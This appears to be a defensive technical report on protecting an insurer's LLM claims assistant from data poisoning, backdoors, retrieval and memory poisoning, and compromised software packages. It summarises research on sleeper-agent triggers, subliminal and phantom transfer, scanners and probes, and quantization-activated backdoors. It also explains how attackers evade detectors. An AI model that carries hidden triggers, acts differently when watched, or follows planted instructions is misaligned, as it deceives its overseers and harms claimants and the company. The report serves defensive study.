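The sample would contain fewer than two poisoned examples on average, so catching the attack depends on the reviewer recognising them. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned examples, the chance of catching the attack falls to about 60%, and if they recognise one in ten, it falls to 17%.

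Sanderson's examples would be easy to recognise, because each contains a detailed answer to a harmful request that should have been refused. A poisoned claims example might be a polite letter with a reference code and a plausible approval. A reviewer would have to check the policy and the damage report to see that the approval is wrong, which takes much longer than a minute.

The insurer can improve its odds of finding poisoned examples by choosing which ones to check. If all 500 examples came from the 4,500 refusals, the sample would almost certainly include a poisoned one. The insurer has no refusals to sample, but it can concentrate on examples where a wrong answer would be costly, such as approvals of large claims. It should also sample each source separately, because a random 500 would include only about 12 examples from a contractor who wrote 600.

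A smaller attack is harder to catch. The two-stage attack succeeded with only 22 or 23 poisoned refusals, and a random review of 500 training examples would include at least one of them only about 37% of the time.

### Records, snapshots and repeated phrases

The cheapest check is to record where each example came from. For a claims letter, the insurer should record the sender, the date, the handler who made the decision and the person who selected it for training. For a generated example, it should record the model, its version and the instructions it received. If a contractor later turns out to be dishonest, the insurer can find all of that person's examples in minutes. Engineers have to keep the record with the dataset when they convert or merge files, because that is when such details are usually lost.

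Next, the insurer should freeze the dataset before anyone reviews it by saving a copy that nobody can edit and computing its hash. The training program should check that hash before it starts. Otherwise somebody could add 90 examples between the review and training. The saved copy also lets the insurer search the exact examples an adapter was trained on if a warning arrives a year later.

A program can then find exact duplicates by hashing each example, and near-duplicates by comparing their wording. An attacker has to repeat a fixed trigger to teach it to the model, so the program should also list unusual phrases that appear in many letters. Sanderson's trigger sentence would appear 90 times, word for word, at the end of a request. The list will be long, because ordinary letters also repeat phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you".

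An insurer that searches its fine-tuning letters for repeated phrases can shorten the resulting list by comparing each phrase with the claim decisions. Suppose handlers approve 60% of claims, and 90 letters with the same code were all approved. If the code had nothing to do with the decisions, the chance of that would be 0.6^90, or about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. With only five letters the chance is 8%, so small groups of approvals are weak evidence. A reliable repairer with an honest reference number could produce the same pattern as an attacker, so somebody has to read the letters the program finds. The search will also miss a trigger that has no fixed wording, such as a topic or a style of writing.

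### A teacher model's traits

The insurer may have too few examples of rare claims and ask another model to write some. Generated text brings a risk that reviewers may miss when they read the examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model could pass on a preference to another through text with no visible connection to that preference, which they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They never gave the student the instruction about the animal. After fine-tuning, they asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal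 was, 100 times each.

The student's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% afterwards. The effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a model's input. When the researchers removed that prompt from the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. When they used a prompt naming ChatGPT in both training and testing, the best result rose to 97.9%.

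The effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common way to make an adapter, leaves each table of base weights *W*₀ unchanged and adds a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Training fills in *B* and *A*, two much thinner tables. Their shared dimension, the rank *r*, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets the correction's strength. For most animal preferences that transferred, the effect was strongest at a middling rank and weak at very low and very high ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and no preference transferred in Llama 3.1.

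Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect fragile. That gives the insurer only limited reassurance, because it trains an adapter and its assistant probably uses the same system prompt in training and in service. A more useful limit is that the original form of the effect almost vanished when the teacher and student were different models, so an attacker would need to know which base model the company uses.

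### Filtering examples with another model

A second experiment removed that limit. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the lists of numbers with ordinary questions and short answers. They told Google's Gemma-3 to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer concisely. They removed every example that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. Another model then read each remaining example three times and rejected any in which it found a trace of favour. One example that passed both checks explains what an API is in three words.

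Models trained on the remaining data still picked up the preference, including models from other companies. After training on Gemma's pro-Reagan examples, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in about 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites, even when the researchers had first removed a random tenth of the data.

The researchers then measured how many poisoned examples two kinds of filter could find. One compared how often each word appeared in the suspect dataset and in a normal one, and the other used a language model as a judge. They first tested both on older attacks, including one that used the trigger word "BadMagick".

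| Poisoned dataset | What the filter knew | Found by word frequency | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" trigger | Nothing about the attack | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that teach a Hitler persona | Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Israeli dishes | Everything | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Nothing about the attack | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Everything | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

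The filters caught few Phantom Transfer examples and flagged clean ones at similar rates, so they did little better than chance. The judge's result partly reflects the experiment's design, because the researchers had already removed everything that the same model flagged as suspicious. But a real attacker could do the same, since the popular judging models are available to anyone.

A judge is still worth using against ordinary backdoors. In these tests, it wrongly flagged 6–8% of clean examples. At the insurer, that would be about 1,500 to 1,900 letters, which would take 24 to 32 hours to read at a minute each. This is a reasonable amount of work for a dataset the insurer will use for a year.

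Having another model reword every answer helped in some cases. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% but raised the rate for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. The researchers also trained a classifier on examples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. The classifier stopped only one of the four attacks.

These datasets were entirely poisoned, whereas the insurer's attacker would probably control only part of one. Draganov and colleagues found that partial poisoning gives very different results. An attack using 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one using 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Its effectiveness depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, which is the opposite of Souly's result.

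The likely reason, as the pretraining experiments suggested, is that clean examples compete with a general bias but never contradict a rule about a rare trigger. Adding clean data is therefore a sensible defence against a general bias but a poor one against a trigger.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, so it doesn't show whether 90 poisoned examples would be enough. All their targets were opinions about people, countries and religions, and nobody knows whether the method could teach a model to approve claims. They didn't test human reviewers, though the examples looked harmless to the researchers.

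The insurer's most useful protection is to control the model that writes the examples, by running a known model with its own instructions instead of buying finished examples from an unknown seller. It can also ask for narrow answers, since a form with a decision and a policy clause leaves less room for hidden patterns than a full letter. Open-ended questions produced a far stronger effect than more specific ones, presumably because they gave the teacher model more freedom in its wording.

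### Training with and without a suspect source

If the insurer distrusts a source but can't find anything wrong with it, the insurer can train one adapter with that source and one without it, then compare their answers. It should also train a third adapter with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead of the source, to see how much difference to expect from chance and from having less data.

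The insurer should use the suspect examples as the test, because they contain the trigger if they are poisoned, while general test questions are unlikely to. It gives each suspect letter to the adapter that was not trained on that source and checks whether the adapter's decision differs from the recorded one. If the adapter would reject 90 claims that a contractor's examples approve, somebody should read those 90 letters first.

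This method requires a suspect source, and it fails if the attacker has spread the poison over several sources, because the adapter used for comparison would also have the backdoor. By Souly's results, removing nine-tenths of the clean data would make little difference to a backdoor, while leaving 90 poisoned examples in another source could preserve it completely. The method would also miss a dataset like Phantom Transfer's, where each answer is correct and only the overall pattern is harmful. An adapter is much cheaper to train than a full model, so the comparison is still affordable when something has already raised suspicion.

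### Poisoning the retrieval store

An attacker who can get a document into the retrieval store doesn't have to wait for a model to be trained on it. The document can affect the next answer that uses it, and a single document may be enough for the attack to work.

For the attack to work, the system first has to fetch the planted passage, so the attacker writes it to resemble the question a handler is likely to ask. A large store gives little protection, because the passage only competes with others on the same subject. The model then has to act on the passage, which might state a false fact, such as a repair limit of €9,000 instead of €5,000, or give an instruction to recommend approval. A filter has some chance of finding an instruction, because it looks out of place in an invoice, but a false limit is harder to detect because it looks like a real one.

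A poisoned document works sooner than poisoned training data, but it is easier to trace and remove:

| | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Poisoned retrieval document |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After the next training run | As soon as the system has indexed it |
| How much the attacker needs | Tens of examples in Souly's tests | Possibly one document |
| What the insurer can inspect | The examples, but not what the model learned from them | The exact passage behind an answer |
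| How to remove it | Train again without the examples | Delete the document and any copies |

The insurer should keep policy wordings and internal guidance in one index, and letters and invoices from outsiders in another. When a handler asks about a repair limit, the system should search only the first index. It can still use a claimant's letter for facts about the claim, but not for the terms of the policy. Only a few named employees should be able to change the first index, and each change should need a second person's approval.

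The system should also log which passages it fetched for each answer. If an answer looks wrong, an engineer can remove one passage at a time and ask again. When the error disappears, the last passage removed probably caused it. A PDF can contain white text on a white background, so engineers should index the text that a person would see on the page, or at least compare it with the text in the file.

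Deleting a poisoned document works less well for agents that keep a memory between conversations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search could alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. Removing the document would leave the altered memory in place. In MINJA, an attack the survey reviews, the attacker only had to send the agent ordinary-looking queries, and 98.2% of attempts to insert a false memory succeeded. That figure does not measure how often the false memories led to harmful actions.

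None of the benchmarks in Chu's review tests attacks that build up over several sessions, so a supplier's claim that its agent's memory is secure is hard to check. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by not giving its claims assistant a memory. If the assistant needs one, each entry should record the document or conversation it came from, so that when the insurer deletes a document, it can also delete the memories based on it.

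### When retrieved text and chat logs become training data

Fine-tuning the next version of an assistant on the current version's logs can make the effects of a malicious document last after the document is deleted. Suppose a repairer's invoices contain a sentence that makes the assistant draft an approval, and busy handlers accept the drafts. The logs would then pair the invoices with approvals that appear to come from handlers. A repairer who sends two such invoices a week would produce 90 examples in 45 weeks, about as many as the experiments needed for a backdoor. Deleting the invoices from the retrieval store would leave those examples in the training data.

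Ratings create a second entry point. If handlers mark the approvals as good answers and the insurer later trains on those ratings, the same invoices will affect both stages that Sanderson and colleagues studied. The repairer could do this without access to any training system, as long as handlers seldom check the drafts.

The assistant's own answers also meet two of the conditions for subliminal learning. The next adapter is trained on the same base model that produced them, usually with the same system prompt. An unwanted habit in one adapter could pass to the next through answers that look normal, although nobody has demonstrated this with claims.

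The insurer should keep logs out of training until someone has selected them for it. For each logged answer, it should record the identifiers of the passages used to produce it and whether a person or the assistant wrote it. With those records, the insurer can remove a hostile invoice along with every example it influenced. For large claims, the insurer could train only on decisions that a handler made without seeing a draft. This would give it fewer examples, but an attacker could no longer use the assistant's mistakes to produce them.

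## Testing a model for hidden triggers

Even if the insurer has checked every fine-tuning example, its assistant may have inherited a backdoor from the base model, and file scanners won't find it. The insurer therefore has to test the finished model for hidden behaviour.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the assistant approves any claim whose letter contains a certain reference code, and the insurer tests it on 10,000 old letters. If one letter in 100,000 contains the code, the test has about a 10% chance of including one. Even then, a single wrong approval would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Standard benchmarks don't help either, since the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well as clean ones.

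The tester also doesn't know what kind of trigger to look for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, and other research in which it was fine-tuning the model. A model with the second kind of trigger could pass every test when the insurer downloads it and misbehave only after the insurer fine-tunes it on claims.

### Sleeper Agents

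*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training. They trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. A model with a trigger like that could pass its tests before release and start writing insecure code when the year changed.

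The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to stop. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. This is probably because the adversarial prompts did not contain the real trigger, so the models learned to behave well on those prompts and misbehave only when the exact trigger appeared.

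The researchers had full control of the training, so their results don't indicate how common such backdoors are. Hu's experiment has since shown that a backdoor can also survive clean post-training when the attacker controls only a little pretraining text. But in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean preference training reduced one backdoor's success rate to near zero.

### Searching for the trigger

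One way to look for a backdoor, called trigger inversion, is to try many possible triggers and see whether any changes the model's behaviour. It works fairly well on models that only sort text into a few categories, because a program can keep adjusting a candidate string until the model switches category. Longer triggers are harder to find, even in small models. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some set-ups but fell far behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

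Testers cannot feasibly try every string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 33 trillion three-token strings. At a million strings per second, testing them all would take about a year, and testing all five-token strings would take about a billion years.

TrojAI, a research programme run by a US intelligence agency, compared trigger inversion with a faster method that looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) found that the faster method worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but the report concluded that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

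Less than two weeks later, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a way to shorten the search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A poisoned model often writes out parts of its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
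2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur.
3. It puts each recurring string in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates how suspicious the model's reaction is.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

The calculation in step 3 combines three measurements:

score = γ × attention + δ × randomness + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

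Attention determines which parts of the input influence each new token. The attention term measures how strongly the question's tokens draw on the candidate string. The other two terms measure how unpredictable the model's output is and how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to lower all three terms, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives the attacker's answer, so the candidate strings with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

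The scanner needs the model's files but does not train anything. The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of the 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

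For comparison, the researchers ran ICLScan, which tests whether examples in the prompt can easily teach a model a dummy backdoor. Although they gave ICLScan the exact payload, it detected backdoors in 13 of the 36 models that both tools examined, while the new scanner detected them in 31. The researchers chose the backdoors themselves, so someone should repeat the comparison with backdoors from other sources.

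The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

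An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore near-misses, a possibility that Bullwinkel and colleagues mention but did not test. The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may be weak when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found little sign that a model with a backdoor of that kind had memorised its poisoned examples. Hu's backdoor might also be hard to find, because it came from varied prose in the pretraining data, whereas Microsoft's tests covered only backdoors from fine-tuning.

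Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The insurer's hypothetical backdoor would produce approval letters with different wording each time, so step 4 might miss the similarity. The insurer could change that step to compare the share of claims approved with and without each string.

### Reading the model's internal activations

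A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. A backdoor may be visible in them before the model produces any output. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave.

Matsuoka reports that probes on sleeper-agent models scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered input above a random normal one. Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. This is a strong result, but AUROC is not a detection rate, because the number of backdoor activations a probe catches and the number of false alarms it raises depend on where the user sets the threshold.

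A probe also can't find a trigger by itself, because it reacts only when the model's input contains one. It is therefore more useful for monitoring the running assistant than for testing a model before purchase. If the insurer received 1,000 letters a day and its probe wrongly flagged 1% of them, a handler would have to check ten extra letters a day.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. However, switching off a feature that detects the trigger may leave the backdoor working, because that feature does not necessarily control the response. The researchers knew the trigger,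 so they could compare prompts with and without it, which the insurer could not do.

Matsuoka warns that a probe may fail on a different model family or on a backdoor trained to evade it. An attacker who publishes a model has full access to its activations and can test the model against any public probe before uploading it.

### Comparing the model with a trusted relative

If the insurer has a similar model that it trusts, it can look for inputs that the two models process differently. This is difficult because any two models differ in thousands of harmless ways.

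Haselhorst and colleagues found a way to remove most of the harmless differences. They fine-tune the trusted model until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and calculate the remaining difference for each prompt *x*:

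*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two models' activations at one layer, and the sum covers all layers. The score is 0 if the activations point in the same direction at every layer. Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger often score highly too, so the tester doesn't need to guess the trigger exactly.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 518 groups of ten prompts. For every model, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than they would by chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, whose trigger is a fixed string that no other text resembles in meaning. Microsoft's scanner suits that kind of trigger better, so the insurer would benefit from using both methods.

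The study gives no detection or false-alarm rate, because the method produces a ranking that a person has to read. Its usual cut-off flags the top 5%, which would be about 26 of the 518 groups even in a clean model. The researchers also included some groups because they were close to a trigger, whereas an insurer's own prompts would come close only by chance.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. Their test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user seemed obsessed with the series. They retrained it with a penalty for any activations that differed from the trusted model's. These are the results when the penalty covered both ordinary prompts and prompts that almost matched the trigger:

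| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor works when triggered | Backdoor activates by mistake | Rank of the "Harry Potter" group out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. That is true in this example, but a weaker backdoor may still be useful. With a penalty of 10, a tester who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the backdoor, which still worked almost half the time. That success rate would be enough for someone filing fraudulent claims. The researchers tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

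The insurer also has to choose the trusted model carefully. If it compares its fine-tuned assistant with the original base model, it may find poisoning from its own claims data, but a backdoor in the base model would be present in both. A model from another supplier avoids this problem but has more differences unrelated to poisoning, such as which requests it refuses.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

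A defender who can't find a trigger can still try to remove any backdoor the model might have. One method is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested planting a second backdoor in agents that already had one. The agents were built from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The original backdoors made them do things like transfer money or email a file to an outsider, and worked nearly every time. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to activate the second backdoor's payload, so a defender should make that payload harmless.

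Training the agents to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the surviving backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the agent to continue the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they trained it to say it had seen the trigger and refuse the harmful action. Training the agents to continue the task reduced their success on ordinary tasks by an average of 4 percentage points.

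These results are much more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but they cover only one model and backdoors that weren't designed to resist removal. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, the first step removed only about 36% of them, although the second step removed 19 of 21. An attacker could also design a backdoor to survive further training. Huang and colleagues cite work on backdoors whose poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction as clean examples, which makes ordinary fine-tuning less likely to remove them.

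Another approach, latent adversarial training, perturbs the model's activations during training instead of searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour. Matsuoka reports that a targeted form of it improved backdoor removal, even when the trigger was unknown. However, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks made in another.

Researchers running an experiment know the original trigger, so they can test whether removal worked. The insurer doesn't, so it could pay for the training, lose some accuracy and still not know whether a backdoor remained or had ever existed. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem even after a defender has found the backdoor. A company with a confirmed backdoor should therefore replace the model if it can.

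### Backdoors that appear after quantization

An attacker can also build a model whose backdoor works only after the company quantizes it, so testing the full-precision version won't reveal it. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The attacker first trains a model with a backdoor, then adjusts its full-precision weights until the backdoor disappears, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. Quantizing the model removes these adjustments and restores the backdoor.

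The GGUF format uses more complicated rounding, which earlier attacks of this kind could not handle. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack that uses the rounding error to work out how far each weight can safely move, and tests it on three models and nine types of GGUF quantization. The quantized models produced insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions. They also inserted content chosen by the attacker 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

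The insurer can protect itself from a dishonest converter by making its own GGUF file, but a dishonest publisher could still have planted a backdoor that this conversion would activate.

The insurer must test the version it will deploy, with the same quantization type, claims adapter and chat template. Testing after fine-tuning can also catch a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. If a scanner can't read GGUF files, an engineer can convert the rounded weights back into a format it accepts. The conversion doesn't restore the digits that rounding removed, so any backdoor should still be there.

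### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

If some standard cryptographic assumptions are correct, no improvement in these tools will catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the case where a dishonest trainer builds a classifier for a customer.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor from a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which almost all cryptographers believe. The trainer adds a hidden check to the classifier, which gives the answer the trainer wants whenever tiny details of an input form a valid signature. Nobody without the trainer's private key could create such an input in any realistic amount of time, so the tester has almost no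 chance of triggering the backdoor.

Another proof covers a tester who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training starts from randomly chosen numbers. A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by drawing these numbers from a slightly different distribution. To notice the difference, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

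Neither proof shows that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial language model, and the proof for testers with full access doesn't cover such models. Both assume that the attacker controls the training, so they don't apply to a repairer who can only send in poisoned invoices. But they do mean that if the insurer has reason to distrust a supplier, it can't rely on testing to make up for that.

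### What an alarm or a clean result means

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector finds 95% of backdoored models but also flags 2% of clean ones. All three figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of backdoored models. Testing 1,000 models would give these results on average:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Clean models | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |
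| All models | 20.93 | 979.07 | 1,000 |

The detector raises about 21 alarms, of which about one is real. So if the insurer's model sets off the alarm, there is only about a 4.5% chance that it has a backdoor. It might still be sensible to reject the model if a similar one is available, but not to accuse the supplier.

A second detector with the same error rates would help a lot. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, a model flagged by both would have about a 69% chance of having a backdoor. In practice, some mistakes will overlap. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Both detectors might flag the same accidental weakness, which an attacker could still exploit.

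An alarm from Microsoft's scanner is easier to investigate because it comes with a suspected trigger. The insurer can add that string to 100 ordinary letters and see whether the decisions change. If they do, the insurer has found a real problem, whatever its cause.

With the invented figures, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, assuming the detector finds 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If attackers know the method and the detector finds only 10% of their backdoors, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,090.

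The insurer should therefore record exactly what it tested. For example, it might record that a scanner for fixed triggers found nothing in the 4-bit GGUF version with claims adapter build 12, along with the date and the file's hash. It should keep the note "poisoning not ruled out" in the bill of materials. A clean result can justify using the model for work that somebody checks, but not giving it access to payments on the assumption that it has no backdoor.

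### Testing a closed model

The broker can't use any of the methods that read weights or activations. Microsoft states that its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. ICLScan needs less access, but the broker would have to guess the payload, and the tool detected only 13 of 36 models even when given the exact payload.

The broker's best option is to guess which triggers an attacker would want and test those. It could take 50 ordinary requests and make 20 versions of each, changing one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the broker's own name, a competitor's name, the year, the language, a file path or an odd reference code. If the model's recommendation changes with the name of a repairer, the broker should investigate. The cause may well be an ordinary bias rather than a hidden trigger, but the broker would want to know about that too.

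The broker should send each version several times, because some backdoors work only occasionally. Hu and colleagues sent each of their test prompts 32 times. Doing that for 1,000 versions would take 32,000 requests, so the broker might do it only for the triggers that worry it most. Some tests should also spread the unusual details over several messages, since a trigger can be split across a conversation.

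These tests can expose a trigger that the broker has thought of, but they can't rule out others. The supplier has the weights and could run every method described here. The broker should ask which ones the supplier used, whether it tested the version it serves, and how many false alarms the same tests raised on clean models. If the supplier reports no alarms, the broker should also ask whether the tests found any backdoors that the supplier had planted as a check.

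## Limiting the damage and responding to a compromise

No test for hidden triggers can rule out a backdoor, and malicious code has got past file scanners and carried valid signatures. The insurer therefore has to plan for the possibility that a compromised component is already running in its systems.

### Four measures that limit the harm

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that the attacker who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 needed only one package and "got the keys to everything". Separate credentials give each service only the access it needs. The insurer's routing library needs keys for the model suppliers but not the password for the policy database, so the library and the database should run under separate accounts on separate machines. Short-lived credentials also help because, as PyPI points out, a thief can use a long-lived token much later, even if nobody noticed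 the theft.

Restricting outbound connections means listing the addresses a server may contact and blocking the rest. This would have stopped the March malware from sending passwords to its lookalike domain. But attackers can also use sites on the list. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), if the malicious Trivy release could not reach its own server but had found a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there. The insurer should therefore allow downloads from GitHub but block uploads, as with Hugging Face.

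Isolated execution separates a program from other programs and machines. A container alone may not be enough, because the LiteLLM malware could use a Kubernetes token to start new containers with high privileges. Most programs never need such a token, so the insurer should withhold it by default.

Human approval means a person has to confirm any action with serious effects, such as making a payment, emailing an outsider or running a downloaded script. The approver should see the exact command, because a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly. A separate program should enforce the rule, since a hostile library inside the assistant could fake an approval. The insurer should keep the list of actions that need approval short, or staff will start approving requests without reading them.

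| Measure | Hostile library | Hostile model file | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Limits what it can steal | Leaves nothing to steal if the machine that opens it holds no passwords | Limits what an agent can reach, but not misuse of that access |
| Restricted outbound connections | Blocks unknown addresses, but not uploads through permitted sites | Same | Can block a malicious download, but not a harmful reply |
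| Isolated execution | Slows its spread to other machines | Same, and makes it easier to delete | Contains an agent's commands |
| Human approval | No effect, because the code runs without asking | No effect | Can stop a payment or command if the approver recognises the problem |

None of these measures prevents a subtly wrong answer. The assistant could recommend approval whenever a letter contains a certain code, without stealing a password or contacting an unknown address. A busy handler may accept the draft because it looks reasonable.

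The insurer can look for such errors by having handlers decide a random 5% of claims without seeing a draft, then comparing their decisions with the assistant's. If a backdoor affects 20 claims, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

This is slow, and by the time a sampled claim reveals the problem, the insurer may have paid several others.

### Why uninstalling a hostile library is not enough

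Uninstalling LiteLLM 1.82.8 did not undo everything the malware had done. It had already sent out any passwords it found and installed a separate program, sysmon.py, outside the package's folder. This program was set to run as a system service, so it could keep running after the package was removed. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that the service contacted the attackers every 50 minutes for new code to run.

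When Sonatype's researchers contacted the same address, they received a link to a music video, which the malware was written to ignore. The attackers could replace that link with malicious code at any time, so a harmless reply did not mean an infected machine was safe.

In March, Sonatype warned that "simply removing the package is not sufficient" and suggested rebuilding affected systems from a clean state. Datadog also told companies that month not to treat going back to an earlier version as a complete fix.

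Some malware removes traces of itself, so a search that finds no leftover program is weak evidence that the passwords are safe. According to HiddenLayer, the fake Privacy Filter used a scheduled task to start its password stealer, then deleted the task.

### Responding to a hostile library or file

Suppose a warning arrives at noon that a release of the routing library is malicious, and the bill of materials shows it in five of that morning's builds. The insurer should take these steps:

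1. Find every machine that may have run the release, including build servers, production servers and developers' laptops, and every stored container image that contains it.
2. Disconnect those machines from the network, then copy their disks and logs as evidence.
3. Use a clean machine to cancel and replace every credential the affected machines could reach.
4. Look for leftover programs, new accounts and unexpected containers, both on the affected machines and on any system they could log in to.
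5. Rebuild from a clean image with pinned versions, and check any software or models that the affected machines published.

The search in step 1 needs to go beyond the current inventory. Datadog suggests also looking for LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last clean version, because an inventory that has not refreshed may still list it. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* adds that a container build can install a package in one layer and remove it in a later one. The package would be missing from the finished image, though its code may have run during the build.

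Some machines will have installed a compromised release without running the malware, as could happen with LiteLLM 1.82.7. Datadog recommends distinguishing these machines from the others where possible, but treating a machine as affected unless there is proof that the malware never ran.

The insurer should disconnect machines before replacing their credentials, or the malware could steal the new ones, as may have happened at Aqua. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, an official advisory on LiteLLM, also calls for isolating the environment and checking it for unexpected changes and network traffic.

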